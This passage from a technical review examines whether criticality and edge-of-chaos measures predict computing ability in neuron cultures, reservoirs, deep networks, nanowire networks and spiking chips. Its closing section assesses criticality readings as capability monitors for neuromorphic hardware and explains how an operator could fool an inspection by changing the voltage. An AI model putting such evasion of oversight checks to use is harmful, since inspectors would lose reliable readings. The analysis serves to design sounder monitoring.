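Cultures without feedback were about as close to criticality as those that received stimuli after hits and misses, and had a slightly higher branching ratio. Yet they did not hit the ball significantly more often than cultures at rest, and they did significantly worse than cultures in either feedback condition. Habibollahi and colleagues conclude that criticality alone is not enough for a culture to learn. Cultures in the silent condition had the highest branching ratio and the smallest exponent gap but slightly fewer hits than those that received stimuli, which suggests that the cultures closest to criticality do not always play best.

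The improvement was small even with feedback. A culture hit about 47 of every 100 balls (0.90 hits per miss), compared with 43 at rest.

The researchers also suggest that being close to criticality may be necessary for processing information well under a heavier load. The experiment did not test this, because they changed the input and feedback but did not directly change the culture's distance from criticality. They could change that distance by giving a culture a low dose of picrotoxin or AP5 during the game. If being close to criticality is necessary, either drug should reduce the number of hits, and the reduction should be about the same for both drugs when they move cultures equally far from criticality. Both drugs can also interfere with the changes in synapses that support learning, so it would be best to test cultures that have already learned to play.

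The measures most clearly detected whether a culture was receiving input. A classifier given only the three measures of criticality could distinguish game sessions from rest sessions with 92% accuracy. Anyone using these measures to monitor a network might therefore conclude that it is capable when it is only receiving input.

### Reservoirs with an adjustable setting

In software, researchers can set the control parameter exactly and leave everything else unchanged. Nils Bertschinger and Thomas Natschläger did this in 2004 with randomly connected networks of simple on-off units. They fed each network a random stream of bits and trained a readout to compute properties of the recent bits, such as whether the number of ones was odd or even. The networks did best near the edge of chaos, where a network responds differently to different inputs without exaggerating small differences.

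In many reservoirs, researchers adjust the spectral radius, ρ, the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of the matrix of connection strengths. When activity is low and there is no input, a small disturbance eventually grows or shrinks by a factor of about ρ at each step. After ten steps at that rate, about 35% of the disturbance remains if ρ is 0.9 and 0.1% if ρ is 0.5, while if ρ is 1.2 it grows to about six times its original size. *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (2026) describes ρ = 1 as a common rule of thumb, since it gives the reservoir a memory without letting old activity overwhelm new input.

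In *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, Fagan (2026) tested reservoirs with spectral radii (ρ) from 0.1 to 1.8. Each reservoir received a noisy mixture of sine waves and had to predict the next value. Fagan measured how much smaller its errors were than those of a rule that predicts no change. Performance improved as ρ approached 1 and worsened at higher values, where chaotic activity amplified the noise.

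Fagan then divided the reduction in error by a measure of how much the reservoir's state changed from step to step, and called the result "intelligence". This ratio also peaked at an intermediate spectral radius, but it measures efficiency rather than ability in the usual sense. A reservoir that reduced the error half as much as another, while its state changed a quarter as much, would count as twice as intelligent. The experiment also used only one task, and predicting the next value of a smooth signal requires little memory.

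Whether a reservoir is at the edge of stability when ρ = 1 depends on its input. In reservoirs like Fagan's, a unit becomes less sensitive as its activity rises, because its output can't exceed 1. At an output of 0.5, its sensitivity is 1 − 0.5² = 0.75 of the maximum. If every unit were at this level, small disturbances would stop dying out only when ρ reached 1/0.75, or about 1.33. Strong input can therefore keep a reservoir stable at values of ρ that would otherwise make it unstable. *Determinants of hyperparameter robustness in connectome reservoir computing* (2026) notes that reservoirs can be useful both below and above the usual value near 1.

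In 2020, Thomas Carroll described two clearer exceptions, in which reservoirs became worse at computing as they approached the point of instability. In one, the reservoir's state no longer depended reliably on the input, so the same signal could produce different responses. In the other, the reservoir was poorly suited to the problem. Carroll concluded that this point is not always the best place to operate. This fits the earlier memory example, in which the best setting depended on how long the network had to remember.

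### Agents that evolve away from criticality

If criticality makes a network capable, simulated evolution should favour it. Sina Khajehabdollahi and colleagues tested this in 2022 with agents that had to find food. A small network based on the Ising model controlled each agent, and the network's distance from criticality could change over the generations. Some populations started near the critical point and others subcritical.

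All the populations that learned to find food well ended up subcritical, including those that started near criticality. Agents evolved to be closer to the critical point on a harder version of the task than on an easy one. Being close to criticality therefore seemed to help more on the harder task, but even there agents did best below the critical point.

Agents whose ancestors had started near criticality still coped better when the researchers changed how long agents lived, and were less harmed by random changes to their genes. Agents from subcritical populations could be just as good at the original task, but often failed badly after such changes. Starting near criticality may therefore help a population adapt to new conditions, even if its members are not near criticality when they perform best. Measuring the evolved agents' distance from criticality would not rank them by skill as the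 setpoint view suggests, because the successful ones had moved away from the critical point.

### Starting weights in deep networks

Deep neural networks, which underlie most modern artificial intelligence, pass signals through many layers of connected artificial neurons. Before training, engineers usually set the strengths of these connections, called weights, at random. The signal fades before it reaches the last layer if the weights are too small, while weights that are too large can make small differences between inputs grow until similar inputs produce unrelated outputs.

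Ghavasieh, Vila-Miñana and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains*, studied this with random weights whose variance is σ² divided by the number of neurons in a layer. For weak signals in a network without biases (constant inputs to each neuron), the variance of the signal is multiplied by about σ² at each layer, so after L layers it is

final variance ≈ initial variance × σ^(2L)

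σ² therefore plays much the same role as the branching ratio, and its critical value in a very wide network is 1. With σ² = 0.98, a signal keeps 94% of its variance after 3 layers but only 0.2% after 300. The corrections that train the network travel backwards through the same weights, so they fade in a similar way. The first layers then receive almost no information about how to improve.

The researchers sent random inputs through untrained networks with 3,000 layers. They defined an avalanche's duration as the number of layers for which the signal stayed stronger than it was at the start, and based its size on the total excess. Sizes and durations followed power laws. In the largest networks, the exponent relation predicted a γ of 1.59, and the measured value was 1.53. For infinitely wide networks, the estimated exponents were 1.34 for size and 1.53 for duration, compared with 1.5 and 2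 for a simple branching process. These estimates are close to the exponents of Barkhausen noise, the crackle that iron produces as its magnetisation changes in small jumps.

The researchers chose σ² for each network width by looking for the straightest power laws, so the power laws are not independent evidence that these networks were critical. The exponent relation is a better check, since they did not adjust the weights to satisfy it. Hidden causes are also less of a concern than in brains, because the network's equations show that it has a transition near σ² = 1.

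Ghavasieh and colleagues then trained networks with 300 layers to recognise handwritten digits. Training began to succeed when σ² was close to 1, or slightly higher in narrower networks. It succeeded across a range of settings, not just at a single point. Starting close to criticality mattered even more in deeper networks, as in the guessing game described earlier.

Being at the edge of chaos was not enough to make a network trainable. When the researchers gave the neurons random biases, the edge of chaos still existed, but training became harder. Once the variance of the biases reached about 0.006, the networks could not learn the task with any weight settings the researchers tried. At the edge of chaos, the similarity between two inputs survives through many layers, but the strength of each signal can still settle quickly at a fixed value, which erases information.

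Susceptibility, which here means how strongly the signal responds to a small change in σ², was a better guide. The setting where it peaked correlated with the setting where training began to succeed, at 0.98 for handwritten digits and 0.99 for a harder set of colour images. These correlations compare groups of networks with different biases, not individual networks. They show that susceptibility can help engineers choose starting weights, but not that it predicts which trained network will perform best.

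All the avalanche measurements came from untrained networks. An untrained network can satisfy the exponent relation and still recognise digits no better than chance (about one in ten). It becomes able to recognise them when training changes its weights. Ghavasieh and colleagues do not generally expect trained networks to remain near criticality, because a task introduces its own typical scales. If they are right, the measurements could show a network moving away from criticality as training improves its performance.

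### Necessary or sufficient

The untrained networks and the Pong cultures without feedback show that criticality is not sufficient for ability. Criticality also does not determine how much information a network can carry. *Optimizing information processing in neuronal networks beyond critical states* compared model networks that were all critical on average but differed in how much the branching ratio varied within each network. Where it varied a lot, activity kept following the same paths, which reduced the variety of patterns even though avalanche sizes still fitted a power law. This variation did not affect the networks' dynamic range, so two critical networks could have the same dynamic range but differ in how much information they can carry.

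Whether criticality is necessary depends on how far a signal has to travel or how long it has to last. If each step multiplies the signal by m, keeping at least a tenth of it after k steps requires

m ≥ 0.1^(1/k)

This gives a minimum of 0.46 for 3 steps, 0.79 for 10 and 0.992 for 300. A network can therefore be far from criticality and still do well on a task that takes only a few steps, which may be why the simulated agents became more subcritical on the easier task. A network that relies on a long chain of steps has to be close to critical unless it has some other way to preserve the signal.

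Engineers help signals get through deep networks by adding shortcuts past some of the layers. Networks with these shortcuts are called residual networks, and many also rescale signals between layers. Ghavasieh and colleagues found signs of criticality in untrained residual networks too, with a transition at a rescaling factor of about 1. But they note that researchers had already trained such networks successfully with factors from about 0.1 to 1, depending on how quickly the network learned. A brain could also preserve information without keeping activity going, for example by strengthening synapses, so a memory that lasts for years does not require a branching ratio extremely close to 1.

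## What criticality predicts in neuromorphic hardware

In hardware, as in software, engineers can move a network towards a critical point and test it on the same tasks at each setting. Srinivasa, Stepp and Cruz-Albrecht (2015), in *Criticality as a Set-Point for Adaptive Behavior in Neuromorphic Hardware*, noted that many designs avoided complex dynamics, which they blamed on a poor understanding of how to build self-tuning systems. They proposed criticality as the target for such tuning. Two later studies, one of nanowires and one of a spiking chip, looked at both criticality and performance.

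### How a nanowire network computes

A typical nanowire network consists of silver wires about 7 micrometres long, with a coating of the polymer PVP about a nanometre thick. The coating lets silver ions through but blocks electric current, so the junction where two wires cross conducts almost nothing at first. A voltage across the junction drives silver ions into the coating, where they build up into a thin metal filament. When the gap between the filament and the opposite wire is small enough, electrons tunnel across it, and the current rises exponentially as the gap closes. If the voltage drops, the filament dissolves. The junction is therefore a memristor, a resistor whose resistance depends on the voltages previously applied to it.

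Hochstetter, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Avalanches and edge-of-chaos learning in neuromorphic nanowire networks*, modelled each filament with a single number that changes with the size of the voltage, V, across the junction:

- Above 0.01 volts, the filament grows at a rate of V − 0.01.
- Between 0.005 and 0.01 volts, it stays as it is.
- Below 0.005 volts, it shrinks at a rate of 10 × (0.005 − V).

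The filament is complete when this number reaches 0.01, which takes one second at a constant 0.02 volts. The junction's resistance then falls from about 13 million ohms to about 13,000.

Junctions influence one another because the voltages along any route between the two electrodes must add up to the applied voltage. When one junction starts to conduct, the voltage across it falls and the voltage across other junctions rises. This can push a neighbour past its threshold, much as one active neuron can activate another.

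To use the network as a reservoir, an engineer applies the input as a changing voltage and records the voltages v₁ to vₙ on many wires. The readout is a weighted sum:

output = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Training sets only the weights, w₁ to wₙ.

### Avalanches at the switching threshold

The control parameter in a nanowire network is the applied voltage. Hochstetter and colleagues simulated a network of 100 wires and 261 junctions in which the shortest route between the electrodes had nine junctions. Each junction needed more than 0.01 volts to switch on, so a conducting route could form only above 0.09 volts. At that threshold, the network's conductance jumped by three orders of magnitude. Once a route had formed, it lasted until the voltage fell below half the threshold. Between 0.045 and 0.09 volts, the network could therefore be on or off, depending on the voltages applied earlier.

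Sipling and colleagues would not call this a critical point, because the conductance jumps instead of changing continuously. Hochstetter and colleagues agree that power laws are surprising near such a transition. They suggest that disorder and dependence on past states produce the power laws, as in some magnetic materials. They also cite simulations where reducing the difference between a junction's on and off states made the transition continuous. Engineers could change this difference by varying the thickness of the coating.

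An avalanche in a nanowire network is a burst of switching. The researchers counted an event whenever conductance changed faster than a set rate, and grouped events into avalanches much as Beggs and Plenz did. They could follow every junction in the simulations but could record only the total conductance of the real network. The size of an avalanche in the real network was therefore the number of sudden changes in total conductance, not the number of junctions that switched.

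| System | Size exponent | Duration exponent | Predicted γ | Measured γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated nanowire networks | 1.95 | 2.25 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Real nanowire network | 2.05 | 2.25 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Critical branching process | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The real network was half a millimetre wide and had about 25,000 wires, estimated from its density. Its avalanches satisfied the exponent relation, and changing the threshold for counting events made little difference. But the exponents are uncertain enough that the predicted γ could be anywhere from 1.05 to 1.35, and even coin flips come close to satisfying the relation. The exponents also differ from those of a branching process, the simplest model of the brain, so a nanowire network probably has a different kind of transition.

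Changing the voltage is a better test, and in simulations it gave the expected results. At 70% of the threshold, avalanches stayed small. At the threshold they followed a power law, and at 5% above it a separate group of very large avalanches appeared. The researchers could not check the lower voltages in the real network because switching there was too weak to detect above the electrical noise. The physical evidence therefore comes from one network just above its threshold. It is still better than the evidence for earlier claims of criticality in nanowires, which relied on slow fluctuations being stronger than fast ones. Hochstetter and colleagues point out that unconnected memristors can produce the same pattern.

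### Nanoparticle networks

Mallinson, Shirai and colleagues (2020), in *Avalanches, criticality and correlations in self-organised nanoscale networks*, summarise similar results, first published by Mallinson's team in 2019, for networks of metal nanoparticles. Researchers make such a network by aiming a beam of particles at a surface that already has electrodes on it, as *Long-range temporal correlations in scale-free neuromorphic networks* explains. Particles that touch form conducting groups, with tiny gaps between the groups. The control parameter is the share of the surface that the particles cover. At a coverage called the percolation threshold, the groups are about to join into a route from one electrode to the other. In a device of limited size, the transition occurs over a range of coverage around this threshold, according to *Self-Organized Memristive Ensembles of Nanoparticles Below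 the Percolation Threshold*.

A voltage makes filaments grow across the gaps, and the current later breaks them by heating them and displacing their atoms. Hochstetter and colleagues explain that this cycle keeps the network near its critical state over a range of voltages, as long as the coverage is right. Nanowire networks, by contrast, produce critical-looking avalanches even at twice the minimum density of wires, but only close to the threshold voltage.

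The electrical signals in the nanoparticle networks had avalanches and long-range temporal correlations like those in brain recordings. A model of these networks gave exponents of 2.0 for avalanche size and 2.3 for duration, close to the nanowire values, so both kinds of network may have the same kind of transition. However, Mallinson and colleagues rely on earlier theory for the idea that criticality maximises computing performance, and their avalanche measurements don't show how well the networks would do a task.

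### The edge of chaos in simulated nanowires

To study performance, Hochstetter and colleagues replaced the constant voltage with a triangular wave that alternated between positive and negative. They changed one filament slightly and measured how quickly the network diverged from an unchanged copy. They averaged this rate over all junctions to get the largest Lyapunov exponent, λ. These results all come from simulations, with 100 wires and 261 junctions in the main network.

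At a peak voltage of 1.25 volts, the dynamics depended on the frequency. At 0.1 cycles per second, λ was −2.6 per second, so a small difference shrank to about 7% of its size each second. At 0.5 cycles per second, λ was 0.4, close to the edge of chaos. At 0.85 cycles per second, it was 4.1, so a small difference grew about 60-fold each second. When the wave is slow, every filament has time to dissolve before the voltage reverses, which erases differences between the two copies. A fast wave leaves some filaments partly intact, and tunnelling then amplifies the differences.

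The task was to turn the triangular wave into four other waves. A score of 1 means a perfect match.

| Target wave | λ with the best results (per second) | Best score | Score in strong chaos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine wave | Anywhere below about 0 | At least 0.98 | About 0.95 |
| Square wave | −2 to 0 | 0.86 | About 0.6 |
| Triangle shifted by a quarter of a cycle | −2 to 0 | 0.69 | About 0.3 |
| Triangle at twice the frequency | About −0.1 | 0.79 | Lower, but above 0 |

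Being near the edge of chaos did not help with the sine wave, which is already similar to a triangle wave. It mattered most for doubling the frequency, where the score was 0 if λ was below about −0.5. Only settings near the edge gave good results on all four tasks. The University of Sydney publicised this work in 2021, so the nanowire network that became useless when a signal overwhelmed it was simulated.

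The researchers changed λ by changing the strength and frequency of the wave, which was also the input for the task. The task was therefore different for slow and fast waves, so some of the differences in score may come from the input and not from the distance to the edge of chaos. An experiment could avoid this by keeping the wave the same and changing the thickness of the coating. The scores also measure only how well the readout fitted its training signal, not how well it would handle a new one.

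The edge of chaos did not coincide with the avalanche transition. When λ was near 0, avalanche sizes fitted a power law only over about a twofold range, so an engineer who looked for power laws would reject the settings that gave the best scores. Hochstetter and colleagues think the range is narrow because the changing voltage starts new avalanches before the old ones have finished. The study did not test performance under a constant voltage at the avalanche threshold, so it does not show that avalanche criticality helps a device compute.

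### The claim about an optimal resistance

Rager and Webster apply criticality to the resistance of a nanowire network. A single signal soon dies out if the resistance is too high, and sets off activity across the whole network if it is too low. They write that the critical resistance between these extremes is optimal for information processing, citing Milano, Pedretti and colleagues (2022), *In materia reservoir computing with a fully memristive architecture*.

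The abstract of *In materia reservoir computing with a fully memristive architecture* reports that a nanowire reservoir with a memristor readout recognised patterns in space and time and predicted time series, with less training than usual. Rager and Webster cite the work as evidence that nanowires can outperform a static system at classifying images. That result supports using a network with changing internal states, but it does not show which resistance is best, and the abstract does not mention an optimal one. To identify one, researchers would have to run the same task at several resistances and find a peak in performance.

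The simulations by Hochstetter and colleagues suggest that no single resistance marks the best state. With a peak voltage of 1.25 volts, the network's conductance rose and fell in each cycle by a factor of about 7,700 when the dynamics were ordered, 7,100 near the edge of chaos and 5,900 in chaos, so the network passed through a wide range of resistances in all three cases. *Brain-like avalanche behavior in filamentary networks of memristive Ag-hBN system* also reports avalanches in both the low-resistance and high-resistance states of a device in which silver spreads through a thin insulating crystal.

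Gianluca Milano, first author of the 2022 paper, wrote in a December 2025 conference abstract, *In materia computing with self-organizing neuromorphic networks*, that it was still hard to understand in detail how the electrical properties and dynamics of these networks relate to their ability to compute.

### A spiking chip with adjustable input

The best evidence from a physical device comes from *Control of criticality and computation in spiking neuromorphic networks with plasticity* (Cramer, Stöckel and colleagues, 2020). They used a prototype of the BrainScaleS 2 chip, which has 32 artificial neurons made of analogue circuits. Each neuron has 32 incoming connections, about a fifth of them inhibitory. The researchers chose how many of each neuron's connections carried signals from outside the chip, and the rest carried signals from other neurons on it.

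A learning rule adjusted every connection, generally strengthening it but weakening it when its signals arrived just after the receiving neuron had fired. This kept each neuron firing at about 20 spikes per second. As in the simulations by Zierenberg, Wilting and Priesemann, less outside input therefore brought the network closer to criticality. The researchers could control the network's distance from criticality by changing the input, without setting each connection themselves.

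When about a quarter of the connections carried outside input, avalanche sizes followed a power law over two orders of magnitude, with an exponent close to −1.5. The branching ratio, m, was just below 1. The measured decay time matched the one calculated from m, with a correlation of 0.998, but this mainly shows that activity decayed exponentially, because both values come from the same signal. Simulations of larger networks gave stronger support for criticality, because the cutoff of the power law grew with the number of neurons, as expected near a critical point.

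The researchers then fixed the connections, sent the network a random series of spikes, and trained a readout on 16 of the neurons. In the sum task, the readout had to compute how many spikes had arrived in the last n time steps of 1 millisecond each. In the parity task, it had to determine whether that number was odd or even. In the third task, NARMA, it had to reproduce the output of a formula that combines the formula's own last n results with recent and older inputs.

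| Task | Best state of the network |
|---|---|
| Sum over 5 steps | Farther from criticality |
| Sum over 25 steps | Close to criticality |
| Parity over 5 steps | Conflicting results |
| Parity over 15 steps | Close to criticality |
| NARMA | Closer to criticality as the task becomes harder |

Performance on the 5-step parity task was better near criticality in the main comparison. But in a later experiment, which switched the share of connections from outside the network between 30% and 80%, the readout did best at 80%, far from criticality. Reducing the number of readout neurons from eight to four made criticality more useful for parity but not for the sum.

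Memory explains most of this pattern. A single neuron's activity carried information about an input for about 60 milliseconds near criticality but only 20 milliseconds far from it. The total information about past inputs stayed fairly constant, as in the one-unit memory model described earlier. Retaining old inputs helps with a sum over 25 steps but interferes with a sum over 5.

The tasks probably tested memory much more than calculation. If the input had the paper's listed rate of 29 spikes per second, more than one spike would arrive in under 1% of 5-step windows and about 16% of 25-step windows. In the other windows, which contain 0 or 1 spikes, the sum and parity tasks have the same answer. The training gave extra weight to rare answers, so they matter more than these percentages suggest. Still, two tasks that overlap this much should have similar best settings, so the switching experiment's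 result is the more plausible one for parity over 5 steps.

Changing the share of outside connections also changes how strongly the task's signal reaches the network. At 30%, about 10 of each neuron's connections carry the signal, while at 80% about 26 do. The network may therefore have done better on simple tasks far from criticality partly because its neurons received a clearer signal. Cramer and colleagues found the same pattern when they changed the rate of the input instead, but that also affects how much signal arrives. Strengthening the connections between neurons while keeping the input constant would be a cleaner test.

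Cramer and colleagues conclude that each task requires its own distance from criticality, and the results for the sum task support this. The network could also switch between states, taking about 50 updates of its connections to move away from criticality and about 500 to move back, which the chip completed in around half a second.

### Long timescales on a larger chip

*Autocorrelations from emergent bistability in homeostatic spiking neural networks on neuromorphic hardware* (Cramer, Kreft and colleagues, 2022) tested whether reducing the outside input to the full 512-neuron version of the chip would again bring the network close to criticality. The decay time rose to more than 500 milliseconds, compared with about 20 milliseconds for a single neuron's voltage, but avalanche sizes did not follow a power law.

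The long decay time had a different cause. With little outside input, the whole network switched at random between a state of high activity and a state of low activity. If it spends an average time of T₁ in one state and T₂ in the other, correlations fade with a timescale of

τ = 1 / (1/T₁ + 1/T₂)

For example, a network that stays in each state for one second on average has a decay time of half a second. With 5-millisecond steps, the usual formula would convert this to a branching ratio of 0.99, which looks almost critical. Cramer and colleagues detected the switching by counting how often each level of activity occurred. Levels near the middle were rare, so the distribution had two peaks. A two-state model also explained the decay time and the largest avalanches.

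In simulations of 256 to 1,024 neurons with little input, the decay time increased with network size and passed one second in the largest network. It increased because larger networks stayed longer in each of two states before switching to the other. Researchers often treat such growth as a sign of criticality, so engineers should check for this kind of switching before they interpret a decay time.

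The two experiments do not contradict each other, because they used different learning rules and different kinds of input. The larger network was also near a transition between high and low activity, although its fluctuations were not critical. But the result on the full chip means the 32-neuron findings may not carry over to larger networks. The 2022 experiment did not include a task, so it does not show whether a network that switches between two states performs better or worse.

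### Network size and differences between devices

The systems that researchers have tested on tasks are tiny compared with the largest neuromorphic hardware.

| System | Size | Evidence about criticality | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real nanowire network (Hochstetter and colleagues) | About 25,000 wires | Power-law avalanches just above the threshold voltage | None |
| Simulated nanowire network (Hochstetter and colleagues) | 100 wires | Lyapunov exponent near 0 | Four changes of waveform |
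| Prototype spiking chip (Cramer and colleagues, 2020) | 32 neurons | Avalanches, branching ratio and decay time | Sum, parity and NARMA |
| Full spiking chip (Cramer and colleagues, 2022) | 512 neurons | Long decay time without power laws | None |

*The SpiNNaker2 chip* (2026) describes a digital chip that can run more than 150,000 spiking neurons, nearly 5,000 times as many as the prototype that did the sum and parity tasks. The paper evaluates the chip by its speed and energy efficiency. *Large-scale neuromorphic modeling of cortical networks on FPGA* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a programmable chip that ran 10,000 neurons to imitate the effects of anaesthesia. Because each neuron had only about seven connections, the team raised the neurons' firing rate, partly to "sustain network criticality". They tracked the network's state by its firing rate and synchrony.

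*Self-organized Criticality in Neuromorphic Nanowire Networks With Tunable and Local Dynamics* (Michieletti, Pilati and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that may reach criticality by themselves. In *Reply to*, a response to a comment on their earlier work, Milano, Michieletti and colleagues (2026) describe a model of nanowire networks simple enough for standard circuit simulators. Researchers could use it to test the computing ability of many simulated networks before building any.

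Hochstetter's and Cramer's teams each changed the setting of a system and recorded how its performance changed, rather than comparing devices of different ability. This can show which setting is best for that system, but a measure that identifies the best setting still may not distinguish a capable device from a poor one.

Cramer and colleagues may already have the data for a first comparison. They ran 100 randomly wired networks at each setting and reported the typical result, so they could check whether, at the same setting, networks with higher branching ratios also scored higher on the longer tasks. Nanowires would allow a more demanding test, because every device has its own arrangement of wires. Researchers could make about 30 networks from the same batch, give them all the same input, and measure each one's distance from criticality before testing it on a range of tasks. A sample of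 that size would give them an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between the measurement and performance. They would also need devices of different sizes to find out whether the measurement predicts performance better than the number of wires does.

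## Would a criticality reading help to monitor capabilities?

Rager and Webster propose criticality as an aid to AI safety. They write that criticality "may be an indicator for intelligence in nanowire networks", and that knowing more about critical systems would help people monitor what neuromorphic hardware can do. They do not say which measure to use or what reading should cause concern.

Rager and Webster worry partly about who could build nanowire networks. Conventional chips require cleanrooms and very precise lithography, but nanowire networks assemble themselves. If someone sold benchtop kits for making them, hobbyists could build them, and governments would find it harder to track progress. The devices would also be hard to interpret, because each has a different tangle of wires and engineers use it as a black box. Rager and Webster see less risk in current networks, whose memory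 is mostly short-term. They would be more concerned if the networks gained long-term memory, or if engineers learned to control how the junctions change.

An inspector could not look up the design of such a device, so a simple electrical measurement that showed how capable it is would be very useful.

### What a monitor needs

A capability monitor should give higher readings for more capable devices and low readings for devices that can do nothing. Its readings should be comparable across devices of different sizes and designs. An operator shouldn't be able to change the reading without changing what the device can do.

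A system with no abilities can still be critical. In the sandpile model, which Per Bak and two colleagues introduced in 1987, grains fall one at a time onto a grid. A site with four grains topples and passes one to each neighbour, and those sites may then topple too. The pile reaches a critical state by itself, with avalanches of all sizes, but it has no task and no way to learn one.

Like a sandpile, a nanowire network without a trained readout can be critical and still produce no useful output, and unlike a sandpile, it is a system someone might want to monitor. Training a readout makes the device capable without changing its junctions, so a criticality reading based on the junctions' activity would stay the same. At best, criticality could indicate what a device might do with a good readout.

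In *Mathematical formalisation of information processing and intelligence in proteinoid networks*, Adamatzky and Mougkogiannis (2026) distinguish dynamics from capabilities in another self-assembling material, tiny electrically active spheres made from amino acids. They point out that a network can oscillate strongly while carrying little information about its surroundings. Their proposed index of intelligence combines information about the stimulus, memory, adaptation, information transfer, task performance and robustness, and subtracts penalties for energy use and complexity. It does not include the branching ratio. They only conjecture that these networks transmit the most information near a critical point.

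Another problem is that a small network and a large one can be equally critical. *OpenPRC* (2026), which describes software for evaluating physical reservoirs, explains that a reservoir with N independent observable signals can compute at most N independent functions of its past inputs. A reservoir of 100 units therefore has a much lower limit than one of 10,000, even if both have a branching ratio of 0.99. An inspector would learn more about that limit by counting the units than by measuring the branching ratio.

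Criticality readings are also easy to manipulate. An operator could lower the voltage during an inspection to make the network look subcritical, then raise it again afterwards. Inspectors could prevent this by testing the device at many voltages themselves. But they would then probably find a critical setting in most working networks, so finding one would do little to help them identify the capable ones.

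### One device over time, or many devices

Following one device over time avoids some of these problems, because the device's size and design stay the same. If engineers have already measured how well it performs at each setting, a criticality reading could show that it has moved to a better or worse setting. The reading would still not detect an improved readout. It could also fail to detect the long-term memory that concerns Rager and Webster, because a device could store information in the resistance of its junctions without ongoing activity. Inspectors could test for such memory directly by training the device, switching it off and checking later what it had retained.

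Ranking different devices is much harder. *Optimal Connectivity of Random Boolean Networks for Reservoir Computing* (Vibe, Hubin and Nichele, 2026) provides unusually good evidence from simulations. Each reservoir had 512 on/off units, and each unit followed a random rule based on the units connected to it. Without input, such networks pass from order to chaos when each unit has two incoming connections on average. The researchers tested 7,560 designs and built 20 random networks from each. The readout had to compute whether most of a few earlier input bits were ones, or whether the number of ones was odd or even (parity).

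The critical value, two connections per unit, was a good guide to the best design when the input reached at least 64 units. On the majority task, networks with two connections per unit were then at most 0.2 percentage points less accurate than networks with the best number of connections. When the input reached only four units, the best number was 2.5 per unit, and networks with two were about 4 percentage points less accurate.

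Individual networks of the same design differed far more. In the best design for each version of the tasks, the most accurate of the 20 networks scored 6 to 28 points above the median. Some networks solved the parity task perfectly even though the median for their design was about 51%, close to guessing. Knowing that a network had the critical number of connections would not have shown whether it was one of these. Measuring each network's dynamics directly might work better, since random wiring could put networks of the same design at different distances from criticality, but the study did not measure those distances.

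### Kernel quality and generalisation rank

Researchers have developed other measures to predict a reservoir's performance without training it for every task. In *Edge of chaos and prediction of computational performance for neural circuit models*, Legenstein and Maass (2007) tested how well the edge of chaos predicts performance, then proposed two such measures. They simulated circuits of 540 spiking neurons at 90 combinations of connection range and strength. The readout had to sort noisy versions of 80 spike patterns into two groups.

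Legenstein and Maass considered the line where the largest Lyapunov exponent is zero an unsatisfactory predictor, even though it ran through the region of best performance. The line does not show how far the good region extends on either side or explain why some settings work better than others. The best region can also change with the task even though the edge of chaos does not. In *Impact of time-history terms on reservoir dynamics and prediction accuracy*, performance also peaked near an exponent of zero, but the researchers decided against using the exponent because they had no justified way to define "near".

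Kernel quality measures how well a network separates different inputs. Researchers give the network many inputs, record its state after each one, and put the states into a matrix, or table of numbers. Kernel quality is the rank of this matrix, which is the size of the largest set of states in which none is a weighted sum of the others.

For example, suppose three inputs produce the voltages (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0) on three wires. The third state is the sum of the other two, so the rank is 2. A readout that computes a weighted sum of the voltages must therefore have an output for the third input equal to the sum of its outputs for the other two, whatever the task requires. If the third state were (1, 1, 1), the rank would be 3, and the readout could produce any output for each input.

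A chaotic network can have a very high kernel quality because it turns every small difference into a new state, including differences that are only noise. Generalisation rank measures this weakness. Researchers calculate the rank again, but use noisy versions of a few inputs, so a lower value is better. Legenstein and Maass proved that this rank, r, closely determines the largest number of inputs that the readout could divide into two groups in every possible way:

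r ≤ largest number ≤ r + 1

In statistical learning theory, this number is called the VC dimension. If it is much smaller than the number of training examples, the readout is likely to do about as well on new examples as on those it was trained on.

Subtracting one rank from the other gives a single score:

rank difference = kernel quality − generalisation rank

Suppose a very ordered network has ranks of 8 and 5, a chaotic one has 100 and 98, and one in between has 80 and 15. The differences are 3, 2 and 65, so the score is highest for the network that separates inputs but is little affected by noise. Legenstein and Maass knew of no theoretical reason to combine the ranks by subtraction, but the difference predicted the best region of their map quite well. The score can also be adapted to the task. For tasks based on firing rates, they treated the exact timing of spikes as noise when they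 measured the ranks.

The method may be harder to use on nanowires. Random noise in every signal makes all the states slightly different, which can raise both ranks to their maximum. Legenstein and Maass largely avoided this because many of their neurons did not fire for a given input and stayed at exactly zero. The voltages in a nanowire network are never exactly zero, so engineers would have to decide how large a difference between states must be to count.

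### Information processing capacity

Information processing capacity, a measure from 2012, shows which functions of its past inputs a network makes available to a readout. Researchers calculate it as follows:

1. Feed the network a long series of random inputs.
2. Choose many target functions of those inputs, such as the input three steps ago, its square, or the product of the last two inputs. Adjust the functions so that they are uncorrelated with one another.
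3. Train a separate readout to reproduce each function, and square the correlation between its output and the target.
4. Add up the results.

If r₁, r₂ and so on are the correlations for the different targets, then

capacity = r₁² + r₂² + r₃² + …

A target function that the readout reproduces perfectly adds 1 to the total, and one it cannot reproduce at all adds 0. The scores for targets that are earlier inputs add up to the network's linear memory capacity. The scores for more complicated targets, such as products of inputs, measure how well the network combines information.

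The total cannot exceed the number of independent signals that the researchers record. In a noise-free network that gradually forgets old inputs, the total equals that number however far the network is from criticality, as in the one-unit memory model described earlier.

This makes the total a poor way to rank devices with the same number of signals. *A hidden bottleneck in classical and quantum linear reservoir computing* (2026) reports that the total may correlate poorly with accuracy on a particular task, although the error can be calculated from the separate capacities that the task requires. A capability monitor should therefore report the separate capacities as well as the total.

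The total is more useful as an upper limit, but that limit applies only to the recorded signals and a linear readout. An inspector who attached 16 electrodes could never measure a capacity above 16, even if an operator with 200 electrodes could get much more from the same network. The result also depends on the inputs, the chosen functions and the length of training. The review *Quantum Reservoir Computing* (2026) therefore recommends reporting capacity under a stated test procedure, and notes that existing comparisons do not rank physical materials universally.

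### Which measure predicts performance best

The evidence does not clearly favour one of these measures. *On the Correlation between Reservoir Metrics and Performance for Time Series Classification* compared four measures across 120 reservoirs for each of two tasks. Performance rose with kernel quality and the Lyapunov exponent at low values, then levelled off. This may be because extra distinct states do not help once a network has enough for the number of classes in the task. The spectral radius was related to performance on only one task, where higher values went with worse results. A measure of how far apart the classes were had practically no relation to performance on either task.

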